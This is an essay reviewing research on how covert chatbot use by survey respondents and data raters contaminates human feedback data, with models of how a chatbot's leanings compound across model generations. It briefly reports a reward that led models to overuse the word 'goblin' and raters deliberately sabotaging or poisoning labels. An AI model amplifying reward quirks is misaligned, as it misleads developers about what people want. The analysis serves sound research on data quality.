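Open-ended survey answers leave more room for ideas than summaries do. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with answers generated by models. The models' answers were more alike and more positive. People wrote more concretely and emotionally, and used more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A developer who wants to know how people talk about these groups needs the hostile answers too, and a contaminated sample would make the public look more tolerant than it is. But models wrote the whole of each generated answer in this comparison, and answers that people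 write with AI help may keep more of the person's view. In the paper's survey of about 800 people on Prolific, which produced the often-repeated figure of one third for AI use, participants most often said they used AI to help express their thoughts.

Rewriting seems to affect wording more than content. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which Sourati and colleagues had three older models rewrite thousands of human texts. Variation in writing complexity fell by 21–50%, while 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the originals. But that score might not reflect the loss of a word like "perhaps", the kind of change Abdulhai and colleagues found in edited student essays.

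*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports an experiment that tested wording and ideas separately. The 644 participants, recruited on Prolific, invented metaphors for experiences such as a boring class and explained each one. One group worked alone. A second group first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, which they could adopt, adapt or ignore. A third group invented their own metaphors and then saw five suggested explanations. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the centre of the others on the same topic, so a higher number means less variety.

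| Help from the model | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| Metaphors and explanations | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Ideas became more alike only when the model supplied them. But when the researchers measured metaphors and explanations together, both groups with AI help were more alike than the group without it. Without help, non-native speakers produced a more varied set than native speakers. When AI supplied the metaphors, the researchers could not detect this difference, but they also couldn't establish that it had shrunk.

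Someone who read the answers one at a time would see no reason to worry about this. A separate panel of 351 people, who didn't know which answers involved AI, rated answers higher for aptness and explanation when the model had supplied the ideas. In an earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser, AI ideas likewise made each short story better but made the stories more similar to one another (summarised in Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*).

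Reviews that pool such experiments find that diversity falls, but they differ on how much. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found a large drop of 0.86 standard deviations, but from only six measurements covering 1,017 participants. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) used 61 measurements from 19 studies and found a small effect, which a conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, gives as 0.33. The smaller estimate is the better guide, but it may be too low for raters who delegate the whole task, because most of these experiments leave the person in charge of the writing (*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, 2026).

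### Do different chatbots restore the variety?

Using many different chatbots may not keep raters' answers varied, because different models can give similar answers. The best-known evidence for this is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 70 models and reports 25 in detail. It collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where 1 means identical. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company, asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, produced the same nine words.

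Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request would score far higher. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, about 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety, so the convergence is real but much weaker than it first appeared.

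The original study did not collect human answers either. "Time is a river" appeared in 80.5% of the 750 metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained from 15 newer models, but the comparison is ancient, and people might use it just as often. The researchers ran a small pilot with crowd workers to collect the human answers they needed to measure homogenisation, but left it out because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

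*Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) offers a partial comparison with humans. It finds that each model has a recognisable style, but that people differ from one another more than models do. The differences between models may also be shrinking. Patel and colleagues compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a test of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Consulting several chatbots probably preserves some variety of ideas, but less than consulting several people.

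### When model help adds variety

Consulting the same model can give each person more ideas but make the group's ideas less varied. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found that people using ChatGPT listed more ideas, in more detail, but that different people's ideas were less distinct. Suppose ten people each think of three ideas that nobody else has, for a total of 30. If each person instead lists one idea of their own and the same five from a chatbot, every list is twice as long, but the group has only 15 different ideas.

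Better prompts help somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety in the embeddings more than tripled. With the most effective prompts, the share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, among those they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a rise that could be due to chance, so much of the added variety may have been in the wording.

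Another proposed remedy is *diverse personas*, where the model takes on a different character for each user or suggestion. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that this can reduce homogenisation when people develop ideas with a model. Personas work less well when the model replaces people. Dong and Yakura gave three models the backgrounds of their human participants, and every simulated set of metaphors was less varied than every human one. The best model reached 75% of the variety of people working alone. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, brought only one model past a plateau, and by then one word in seven was gibberish.

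Translation is a more promising use. Non-native speakers in the AI groups could work with the model in their own language and have it translate their answers, and 37% did. Their metaphors were the most varied on average, though this result is tentative because the writers chose whether to use translation. Designers can build such options into sanctioned assistance, but the suggestions it displays may also make answers more alike. A rater who covertly uses a chatbot to save time has little reason to ask it for an unusual answer.

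### Disagreement as information

Raters may disagree because some are careless, but also because two answers are equally good or because people want different things. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 preference ratings for each of 500 pairs of answers and found that raters often split widely. With only one or three raters per pair, a developer could easily mistake such a split for a clear preference.

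A reward model can use the split, because under the Bradley–Terry model the share of raters who prefer A determines the gap between the two scores. If 55% prefer A, the gap is

ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

If 40% of the labels instead come from a chatbot that picks A, the recorded share is 73% and the gap is about 1.0. The reward model then learns the preference people hold, but five times as strongly. Developers who keep only the majority verdict discard much of the information about how strong the preference is, even when their data is clean.

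In Jiang and colleagues' data, scores from existing reward models and LLM judges matched average human ratings less well when raters disagreed or thought the answers were similar in quality. Part of that drop is statistical, since nearly tied answers are harder for any judge to rank. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) finds that, on its task, models agreed with one another several times more than they agreed with human readers. This suggests that raters who copy models would also agree with one another too much.

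That extra agreement can mislead a developer, because agreement between raters is a standard check on label quality. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer in every pair. Two raters who work alone then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Now let 40% of the raters copy every choice from a chatbot that sides with the majority. Both raters in a pair are copiers with probability 0.16, exactly one is with probability 0.48, and neither is with probability 0.36. Their expected agreement is

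0.16 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.58 = 0.70

Correcting for chance doesn't remove the problem. Cohen's kappa, a common corrected measure, rises from 0.16 to 0.41 if each position on the page wins half the time. Agreement would still rise to 61% if the chatbot chose at random but gave every copier the same choice. It would fall only if the chatbot usually sided with the minority. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) describes a similar effect in written answers as "artificial consistency across responses".

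Higher agreement among labelers might be a real improvement when they are following a style guide, provided the chatbot applies it correctly. But when the labels are meant to record what people think, higher agreement is a reason to examine them more closely, unless the instructions have become clearer or the comparisons easier.

The check can also make contamination worse. In the example, a rater who copies agrees with the other raters 82% of the time on average, while one who works alone agrees only 63% of the time. A vendor that dropped everyone below 75% would keep only the raters who copy.

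## The loop from model to rater to the next model

After a lab releases a chatbot, raters covertly ask it to pick the better of two answers or to write an example answer, then submit its output as their own. The lab trains a successor on these submissions, and raters on later projects may consult that model in turn. A tendency in the first chatbot can be passed through several models this way, growing or fading over time.

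In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues linked their Mechanical Turk findings to this kind of recursion. They feared that later models would perform worse and that the values encoded in earlier models would gain influence.

### Copied text and copied choices

Suppose the chatbot often ends its replies to grieving users with a list of tips. The next model can pick up this habit through text or labels.

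On the text route, a rater has the chatbot write an example answer and submits it. Fine-tuning teaches the successor to imitate the examples it is given, so if 58% of them end with tips, roughly 58% of the successor's answers will too. The successor also picks up the chatbot's wording and mistakes, and sometimes traits that no reader can see in the text. But labs now buy far fewer example answers from people than they used to, so less chatbot text reaches the successor this way.

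On the label route, the rater submits only the chatbot's choice between two answers. If 58% of the labels favour the answer with tips, adding tips raises the reward, and the next model may add them far more than 58% of the time. The label route can therefore exaggerate a leaning that the text route would mostly reproduce.

### When a leaning grows

A small model shows what this difference does over several rounds. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose people prefer the answer with tips half the time and the chatbot prefers it at a rate m. If raters copy a share c of their labels, the proportion of labels that favour tips is

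y = 0.5(1 − c) + c·m

Let g be the factor by which training exaggerates a leaning in its data. The next model then favours tips at the rate

0.5 + g(y − 0.5)

which differs from one half by g·c·(m − 0.5). Each round multiplies the leaning by g·c, so it fades if g·c is below 1 and grows if g·c is above 1.

If m is 0.7, c is 0.4 and g is 1, the next model favours tips at a rate of 0.58 and the one after that at 0.532. If g is 3 instead, the rates are 0.74 and 0.788, and by the sixth round the formula gives an impossible rate above 1. A version that works with odds keeps the rate below 1, and it levels off at about 0.85.

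The weight of the drift penalty, β, gives a rough value for g. As in the flattery example, training from a neutral start multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(advantage/β). Here the advantage is ln(y/(1 − y)), which is about 4(y − 0.5) for a small leaning. Converting the odds back into a rate divides by 4, so g is about 1/β. A leaning therefore grows if c is larger than β. With β at 0.1, that would mean more than one label in ten being copied. Real training usually stops short of the theoretical optimum, and labs may rescale the rewards, so g could be much lower.

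Contamination can do harm below the threshold as well. If people prefer tips at a rate p instead of exactly half the time, and g·c is below 1, the loop settles at

0.5 + g(1 − c)(p − 0.5) / (1 − g·c)

With p at 0.55, g at 2 and clean labels, the model ends up favouring tips 60% of the time. With c at 0.4, it ends up favouring them 80% of the time, because each round feeds the exaggerated preference back into the labels. But if g is 1, the formula gives p for any c below 1, so contamination only delays the return to what people actually want.

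The illustration leans on several assumptions:

- The model favours the trait as much when it judges answers as when it writes them. This is plausible, since judges tend to favour text that they find predictable, but it needn't hold for every trait.
- c stays the same. Better chatbots may tempt more raters, and with g at 3, a rise in c from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough to cross the threshold.
- Every successor starts from a neutral model. If the lab continues from the previous model instead, the drift penalty protects the leaning that is already there. People who are indifferent push neither way, so the leaning grows for any c above zero.

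### Model collapse and its critics

Most research on models that learn from earlier models concerns model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. Rare material disappears first, and later the output may look little like the original data. The main cause is sampling, because anything too rare to appear in one generation's output is lost to later generations.

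Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models produced more of the text that the original model found likely, along with some that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

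The loss of rare material resembles the loss of minority views that copying causes among raters, but the experiment differs from rating in other ways. Nobody chose between answers, and in the harsher version a model wrote all the data, which corresponds to c = 1. The collapse also comes largely from errors that accumulate by chance, whereas a chatbot with a stable bias pushes the labels in the same direction every time.

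Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data doesn't normally replace old data. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, then had each generation write new stories for training the next. The error on test stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the earlier stories as well. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, the error has an upper limit if data accumulates, because round i adds error in proportion to 1/i² and the sum of these terms is finite.

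Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly in a similar experiment with pictures of faces, and details such as glasses disappeared. The "real" stories in the language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that experiment tests whether keeping the original dataset helps, not whether human writing has any special benefit.

For preference labels, accumulation is less realistic than for web text. Labs need fresh ratings as their models change, and labels from before ChatGPT compare answers from much weaker models. Even if the lab keeps every label, the threshold in the illustration doesn't move. Suppose it starts with one clean batch, adds an equal batch each round and trains on all of them. With g at 3 and c at 0.4, the next three models favour tips 62%, 62.8% and 63.4% of the time. After n rounds the leaning is roughly proportional to

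n^(g·c − 1)

so it still grows when g·c is above 1, though here it would need more than 30 rounds to get back to 70%. Old labels buy a great deal of time.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They expect models pretrained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data to lose some rare material but not to decline catastrophically. They also note that in one of Shumailov's simple models, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the number of data points times the entropy, a measure of variety. For the web, this means trillions of generations.

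Preference datasets are far smaller, but the same reasoning suggests that chance is still little concern. In a set of 160,800 comparisons, the size of the one Wu used, an even split of opinion would take on the order of 100,000 generations to disappear through sampling alone. A shared bias remains a concern because it can grow much faster, as in the illustration, where it rose from 70% to almost 79% in two generations.

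Researchers haven't settled how much real data a lab needs. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed proportions of human data don't stop collapse but that a sufficient amount does. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. In the illustration, the share of genuine labels has to exceed 1 − 1/g, which is 9% if g is 1.1 and 67% if g is 3, so a figure from one kind of training may be of little use for another.

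### Loops with someone choosing

Feedback data differs from scraped text because somebody has selected it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which users see K outputs and keep one, and the next model trains on the outputs they kept. If it trains on nothing else, the average reward rises to its maximum and the variance of the reward falls to zero. When K is very large, t rounds have the same effect as one run of RLHF with the drift penalty β set to 1/t, so more rounds are equivalent to a weaker penalty.

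Mixing in real data limits the drift. The paper shows that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if selected synthetic data makes up less than 1/K of the mix, where K is the number of outputs each selection chooses from. Selection can multiply an output's frequency by at most K, so K has much the same role as g, and the condition has the same form as g·c < 1. For pairs, the limit is one half. However, the share here counts model-written outputs rather than choices made by a model, and drift is possible but not certain when the share exceeds the limit.

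An experiment with small photographs in ten classes shows how a side effect can build up. A classifier chose pictures, favouring those it could classify confidently, whatever their class. The classes still became increasingly unequal over ten rounds, but they stayed roughly equal when real photographs made up two-thirds of the training weight.

Ferbach and colleagues assume that the choices follow a fixed preference. If that preference is people's own, the loop gives them more of what they like. But a rater who copies a chatbot's choices supplies the chatbot's preference, which changes from one model generation to the next.

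*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers what happens when some of the choosers are malicious, and finds that a limited amount of real data doesn't protect the model from them. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage training. Such sabotage is poisoning rather than contamination, but a chatbot's bias is consistent, and in that respect it is more like an organised attack than like random error.

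*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest formal match to this loop. After each round, users' preferences move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's output. If the generative model trains only on what users select, an output with a large enough initial advantage displaces all others and preferences settle on it, so the result depends on where the system started. If each round includes enough reference data, the system instead reaches the same mix of outputs from any starting point.

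Copied labels move towards the model's preferences, as this analysis requires, but the raters' own preferences may not change. If raters stopped consulting chatbots, their labels would immediately reflect their own views again, whereas Wei's users would keep the tastes that the model had given them. Contamination should therefore be easier to reverse than a change in users' tastes, provided that the lab can get clean labels. That may be difficult, because reference data bought from the same raters may be contaminated too.

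Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled beliefs instead of tastes. One language model learns from N − 1 people, who learn from it in turn, and both sides treat what they hear as independent evidence. A person's opinion thus comes back as apparent confirmation. If λ₁ is the model's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the model, the group settles on a false belief when

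(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough. The double counting closely matches the problem of contaminated labels, since labs treat preference data as independent of the model. The rest fits less well, because these people come to believe what the model tells them, while a rater in a hurry may believe nothing. The low threshold also depends on trust staying the same as the group grows, which the researchers doubt.

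These loops feed a model's output back to its own successors, but raters may consult a competitor's chatbot instead. If two labs' raters consult each other's models, the leaning passes back and forth between the companies, and the g·c threshold still applies. If they consult a model that never learns from contaminated data, there's no loop, so that model's leaning reaches each new model once without compounding. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) similarly finds that a model in a network can train entirely on another's output without collapsing, as long as everything it learns from traces back to stable sources.

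It may also matter which raters keep working without a model. In the simulations in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023), fresh human data sustained diversity best when it came from the most unusual users, and a small amount had a large effect. A dataset with a low c could still lose much of its variety if the most unusual raters are the ones who copy.

### Has it happened in a deployed model?

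No published study appears to have traced a leaning from a chatbot, through raters who covertly use it, into a successor model, but there is evidence for parts of this loop. Cox's report on the OpenAI contractors covers the raters' step and links it to model collapse, but does not measure any later model.

Qiu and colleagues looked for a wider loop that runs through ordinary users. They analysed about 838,000 conversations from a site that gave free access to ChatGPT, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of GPT. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures indicated a loss of variety, but only two of the results were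 statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. Even if the loop is real, it runs through what users think and write about and doesn't involve raters copying a model's verdicts.

The best-documented case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. Use increased further with GPT-5.4 and was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", or about 78 times the rate in other ChatGPT responses.

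The cause was a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied it only under the Nerdy setting, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that setting. OpenAI then found many answers with these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers become training examples and make the habit stronger. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even without the Nerdy setting.

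This is strong evidence for the later steps of the loop. A slight preference in a reward became a conspicuous habit, spread beyond the setting that produced it, and passed through model-written text into a successor. The case doesn't show the first step, because OpenAI knowingly reused its own models' output and no rater had passed it off as human work. OpenAI mentions that such habits could also spread through preference data, but it reports finding them only in fine-tuning data. References to goblins are also unusually easy to notice, while a growing tendency to use lists or offer reassurance might have been mistaken for ordinary politeness.

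Training openly on model output is common. Nvidia, for example, uses invented personas in training its Nemotron models, and *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) presents a framework for generating synthetic data. Even open use of model output can create a loop. Pure AI feedback is equivalent to a c of 1, so if each model judged its successor's answers with no other influence, a leaning would grow whenever g was above 1. But the lab knows which labels came from a model, so it can choose a different judge, change the written principles, or add human labels to counter a bias it has found. If those human labels are contaminated, they may add more of the same bias.

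## AI help that is allowed and AI help that is hidden

A lab whose raters secretly ask chatbots for help could instead give the raters a model to use openly. The lab would then choose the model, decide what it shows, and know which labels it may have influenced. When raters use chatbots secretly, they make these choices themselves, and the data doesn't record them.

| | Sanctioned assistance | Covert use |
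|---|---|---|
| Which model | The collector picks it, and can avoid one related to the answers under review | Whatever the rater has open, possibly the model under test |
| What the rater sees | The collector decides, and can show sources without a verdict | Usually a verdict with reasons |
| Record of use | The collector can log it | None |
| Unassisted raters for comparison | The collector can set some aside | Nobody knows who worked alone |

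Collectors don't always use these advantages. *AIANO* (2026) presents an annotation tool with built-in AI help, which 93.3% of test users found useful, but its developers did not record detailed data on how people used the help. People who later work with such labels therefore know little more than that a model was available.

An AI suggestion can sway a rater whether researchers provide it or the rater gets it secretly. Researchers can rarely observe hidden use as it happens, so experiments with permitted help are also the best evidence of how hidden help affects raters.

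### What a suggestion does to a label

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators. In the main task, people read quotes about health and vaccination from community conversations in New York and marked which of 20 themes each quote touched on. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked alone. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or options already highlighted on the form.

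Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote when they worked alone and 66 to 79 seconds when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, which the researchers had expected to save time. Some of the extra time may have gone on an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted annotators felt more confident in their answers.

They also adopted most of what they saw. Panels that worked alone chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested, while assisted panels chose 81% to 87%, even when the list openly came from AI. If the assisted panels still chose everything they would have chosen anyway, the share of the remaining suggestions that they accepted was at least

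(81 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 68%

and at most 78%. This wasn't simple inattention, because assisted annotators failed the built-in comprehension questions no more often than the others.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were identical in both cases. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions.

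The findings about the community changed too. Unassisted panels found four quotes in which someone based a vaccination decision on data. Assisted panels found 19, which made this motive as common as wanting to get back to normal. GPT-4 may have applied a reasonable but broader definition of relying on data, but asking people who have already seen its answer can't settle whether it did.

### Dividing the work by confidence

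Another way to combine people and models is to give each the items they handle better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by its chatbot, Gemini. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate, and trained fact-checkers supplied the gold labels.

The team built an AI checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro that searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the checker's confidence. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters recruited on Prolific and 80.6% for the raters' majority vote.

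People did better than the checker where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. If a lab sends a share s of the items to people, who are right at a rate a_h where the model is right at a rate a_m, total accuracy rises by

s × (a_h − a_m) = 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

which brings it from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with help for the raters, showing them the checker's search results and quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. The human majority was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and total accuracy reached 91.3%.

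The help may account for less of this than it appears to. Raters from earlier rounds could join the assisted one, and they were improving with practice. In a later round with the same pool, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing to these practised raters gave 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the search results and quotations, a negligible difference. The team also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

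*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a much wider range of questions. Its 1,886 items came from nine sources and included graduate-level science, long documents, factual questions and conversations that might involve deception. On the test items, GPT-5-mini was correct 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from three to five lay participants was correct 49.9% of the time. Routing by confidence reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance.

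In this study, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so perfect routing could have raised accuracy by only about nine percentage points. Actual routing achieved less than a twentieth of that gain, because the model was often about as confident when wrong as when right. People slightly outperformed the model on one of the three deception sets, but the model's confidence on deception items gave no indication of whether it was right.

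Jain's checker had two advantages over GPT-5-mini. Its confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well, and it did only one kind of task. A lab would need to check that both are true of its own model before relying on routing.

### When people follow the model's mistakes

Over-reliance means doing worse with help than without it on items where the assistant is wrong. Jain and colleagues tested for it by showing different groups of raters different parts of the checker's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the groups.

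| What raters saw | Checker right | Checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The checker was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so x, the accuracy on the rest, has to satisfy

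0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × x = 69.8

Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict gained the most when the checker was right and lost the most when it was wrong. Overall, these beginners did no worse than raters without help, so over-reliance doesn't always lower accuracy. But the help made practised raters in the later round less accurate. They were right on 74.1% of these sentences without help and on only 70.0% when they saw everything, including the checker's confidence.

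The researchers warned raters in the tutorial that the assistant made mistakes, and described each verdict on the page as a prediction that could be incorrect. Showing the verdict without reasons or a confidence score led to a smaller drop that fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also tried a debate format, with arguments in one output that the sentence was accurate and in another that it was not. Raters who saw both sides didn't over-rely on either, but they did no better than raters without help, perhaps because they ignored so much text.

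Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their answers right. On sentences that the checker got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of raters who worked alone from 61% to 67%, but raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, also found no consistent effect of a bonus in an experiment with 2,784 people. Participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control the errors. All participants had to mark wrong figures, and half also had to enter the right ones. This extra step led people to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures. Their accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures.

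People who disliked AI and automation caught more of the errors. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start made no difference to how people treated later ones. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of mistakes that required them to understand the reporting rules.

Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. For 122 of the items on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points on items the model got right and 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition, since people did no worse than they would have alone. But they seldom corrected the model, and they tended to settle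 on its first suggestion even when the second was right.

### Where mixed work has paid off

Other projects have obtained better data by letting people consult models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI built a set of 26 million preference pairs for training reward models. Fewer than 20 annotators labelled a small part of it, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, and models labelled the rest using the human labels as a guide. The annotators were allowed to use search engines and leading chatbots, but not to let a chatbot make the decision.

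The team tested three ways of working. For each, it trained a reward model on the resulting labels and averaged the model's scores on standard benchmarks. The starting score was 71.0.

| What annotators had | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, plus model-written notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and chatbots | 3.2 |

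In a separate test, a group of models that filtered the data without human guidance added 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3. People working with models did much better than either did alone.

This is good evidence that permitted help can improve preference labels, with some limits. The experiment didn't separate chatbots from search engines, so much of the gain may come from ordinary fact-checking. Annotators labeled a different set of pairs under each way of working, which could account for up to 0.6 points. About three-quarters of the pairs in the whole collection had a fairly objective answer, and the annotators prioritized such pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The result therefore provides little evidence about questions of taste.

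One of the paper's supporting figures also has the flaw that Schroeder and colleagues warn about. On objective pairs, labels from the full combination of models, people and retrieved examples matched the gold labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for people without chatbots. But the annotators who made the gold labels had chatbot help, so the comparison favours methods that also use chatbots. Liu and colleagues still call their gold labels human annotation. This is acceptable for their purpose because they disclose their protocol, but a later user who sees only the word "human" could easily be misled.

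An older approach gives the rater criticism instead of an answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers, described them, and rated several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell which critiques had found them. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT with RLHF on these ratings, and it caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each example.

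Contractors who worked with the critic model received a form that already contained its comments. They often deleted some comments and less often added their own. The resulting reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people alone, and contained fewer invented problems than the critic's own reviews. The contractors thus mainly filtered the model's comments and did not make the reviews more complete than the critic's.

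OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor read its criticism and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating that much in 6% of cases. Part of this gap arises because the critic had flagged the answers in the first group as suspicious. Some contractors may also have believed false criticisms, which the test could not detect because it had no independent answer key. McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could bring new and consistent biases into the labels, which might make RLHF worse. They did not test this by training a chatbot on the assisted labels.

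Later tools differ in what the model contributes. Jain's most useful assistant supplied evidence and left the criticism to the rater. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which reverses CriticGPT's arrangement, people write a critique of a model's video caption, saying what is wrong and how to fix it, and the model uses the critique to rewrite the caption. The person provides the judgment, and the model provides most of the wording.

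### What this implies for a hidden chatbot

A rater who secretly pastes two answers into a chatbot and asks which is better will usually get a verdict with reasons, the combination that produced the worst over-reliance in experiments by Jain and colleagues. The covert rater also has less motive to check the verdict. Every form of help tested in those experiments made raters slower, presumably because they spent time reading it. Someone who uses a chatbot to save time has to skip most of that reading.

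Raters are probably most tempted to ask a chatbot about hard comparisons, where they are also least able to notice its mistakes. Beck's participants missed more than two-thirds of the errors that required understanding the rules to spot. A programmer who can't tell which of two solutions is correct would have similar trouble spotting a chatbot's mistakes.

Copying may still improve the labels on average. If Jain's raters had copied the checker on all 1,918 sentences, they would have been right 87.7% of the time instead of 75.1%. The loss falls on the items that a lab sends to people because its own model is unsure of them. If one rater decides each of these items and copies a share c of the answers from that same model, the gain from routing shrinks to

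s × (1 − c) × (a_h − a_m)

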